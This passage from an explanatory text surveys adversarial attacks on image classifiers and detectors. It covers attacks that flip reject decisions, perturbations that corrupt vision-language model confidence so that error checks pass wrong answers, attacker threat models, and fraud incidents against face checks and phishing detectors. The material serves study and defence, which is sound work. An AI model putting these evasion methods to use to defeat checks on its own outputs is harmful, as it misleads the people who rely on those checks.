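### Attacks on the decision to reject

An adaptive attacker can also target the decision to reject instead of the label, so that the classifier accepts the unlisted fish or rejects a real hammerhead.

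Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested both attacks on detectors for unknown classes. They proposed ROSS, a defence that adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and takes the median of the detector's scores. High scores get a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores agree, because the scores of unknown images tend to vary more. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over six unknown datasets, when the attacker tries to get unknown images accepted.

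| Detector | Changes up to 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| fDBD | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| ROSS with confidence | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

At an AUROC of 0.04, the ranking is almost completely reversed, so a confidence threshold would reject known objects and accept unknown ones. ROSS prevents this reversal, but at 8/255 it is only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, its best score at that limit was 0.45.

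These figures may also be too high. Stoica and colleagues aimed their main attack at the underlying score, without taking ROSS into account. They also attacked ROSS itself, but that attack was about three percentage points weaker, so they conclude that the main attack is a fair test. Carlini and Wagner's experience with random switching suggests more caution, since their first attack on a randomised detector also failed for reasons that had little to do with the detector's strength.

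More noise improves robustness but worsens performance on unaltered images. With ROSS applied to a third score, GEN, increasing the noise level from 0.025 to 0.25 raised the AUROC under the strongest attack from 0.19 to 0.50 but lowered it on unaltered images from 0.91 to 0.59.

Attackers can corrupt confidence on known objects in the same way. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered pictures by up to 8/255 while requiring a vision-language model to give the same answer as before. The alterations lowered the model's confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones. They tested seven confidence measures on four models and three sets of questions, and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations.

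A system that relies on such a score to catch errors can perform worse than one with no check. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered pictures. Under attack, it let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test, where half of the answers were wrong, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

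That attacker could see inside the model and knew which answers were right. A weaker attacker, who assumed that confident answers were right and the rest were wrong, still lowered the AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two confidence measures tested. Having a separate model check the answers helped only when the attacker had no access to that model.

With this attack, the kind of image is no longer enough to tell who is responsible for the failure. If the model has already mistaken an unaltered image of a hammerhead for a great white, the error is an ordinary misclassification. The attacker leaves the wrong label unchanged but stops the system from catching it.

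### Do real attackers need tiny changes?

Most research on adversarial images assumes that the attacker receives a random photograph and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found this assumption in well over fifty papers on defences and asked which real attacker it describes. They distinguish five degrees of freedom:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes that nobody can notice | They found no compelling one |
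| A given image with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything with the required kind of content | Spam in the form of a picture |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who watch an illegal stream want it to escape the filter, so they tolerate cropping, borders or footage filmed off a television screen. A spammer draws a picture from scratch, so it doesn't have to stay close to an original. In the last case, only the attacker sees the image, so a fooling image would work. This scheme therefore has a natural place for fooling images, unlike the two taxonomies.

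In the best-known example, researchers made stickers that cause a classifier to misread a stop sign. Making the stickers takes skill, and they may not work on another system. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign can instead put a bag over it or knock it down. The car must also cope with signs that the wind has blown over and junctions where a sign is missing. A classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads more ordinary signs could make the car less safe.

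The logic of hardness inversion still supports testing with tiny changes, since a system that fails against a restricted attacker will also fail against a freer one. A low score is therefore a bad sign whatever real attackers do, although a high score offers little reassurance. Vassilev and colleagues also defend tests that assume an attacker with full knowledge of the system. They accept that this assumption is very strong, but they see the tests as a way to examine the worst case and compare defences.

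Subtlety can also help an attacker who doesn't strictly need it. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less visible attack may be easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. The 2026 attacks on commercial chat models, which used subtle alterations to disguise a person's identity, suggest one case where subtlety matters. If people see the picture alongside the model's answer, an obvious alteration would make them doubt both.

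These replies justify research on tiny changes as a minimum test and as a way to study how networks work, but they don't show that it is the best way to protect a particular product. To find that, a developer has to start with what an attacker wants, what other methods would achieve it, and how much effort each option takes.

### Working out the cause of a real failure

The incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe mostly fit Gilmer and colleagues' account. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check. People wore masks, showed pictures or videos of somebody else, or used deepfakes (synthetic images or video of a person). Many wanted to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a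 $2.5 million fraud.

The false documents and the claims for money make the malice clear in these cases. The image alone would show only a person with unusual hair. People also wear wigs for innocent reasons, and a face check that fails on such a person has made an ordinary error.

A second case comes from a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector passed pages to human analysts when its classification was uncertain. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 that attackers had adapted to escape detection. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images, and the researchers found no sign of the optimisation methods used in laboratories.

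This is good evidence that simple methods are common, but it can't show that sophisticated ones are rare. The researchers looked at pages the detector was unsure about. A successful search would produce a page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, so the analysts would never have seen it.

Other evidence can help an investigator decide whether somebody searched for an image that would fool the classifier. A run of nearly identical submissions before the failure suggests a black-box search, and comparing the image with the original photograph would reveal a slight alteration. The absence of such a run is only weak evidence against a search, because an attacker who uses a substitute model needs only one submission. Even proof of a search doesn't establish the motive, since security researchers test real systems with the same methods.
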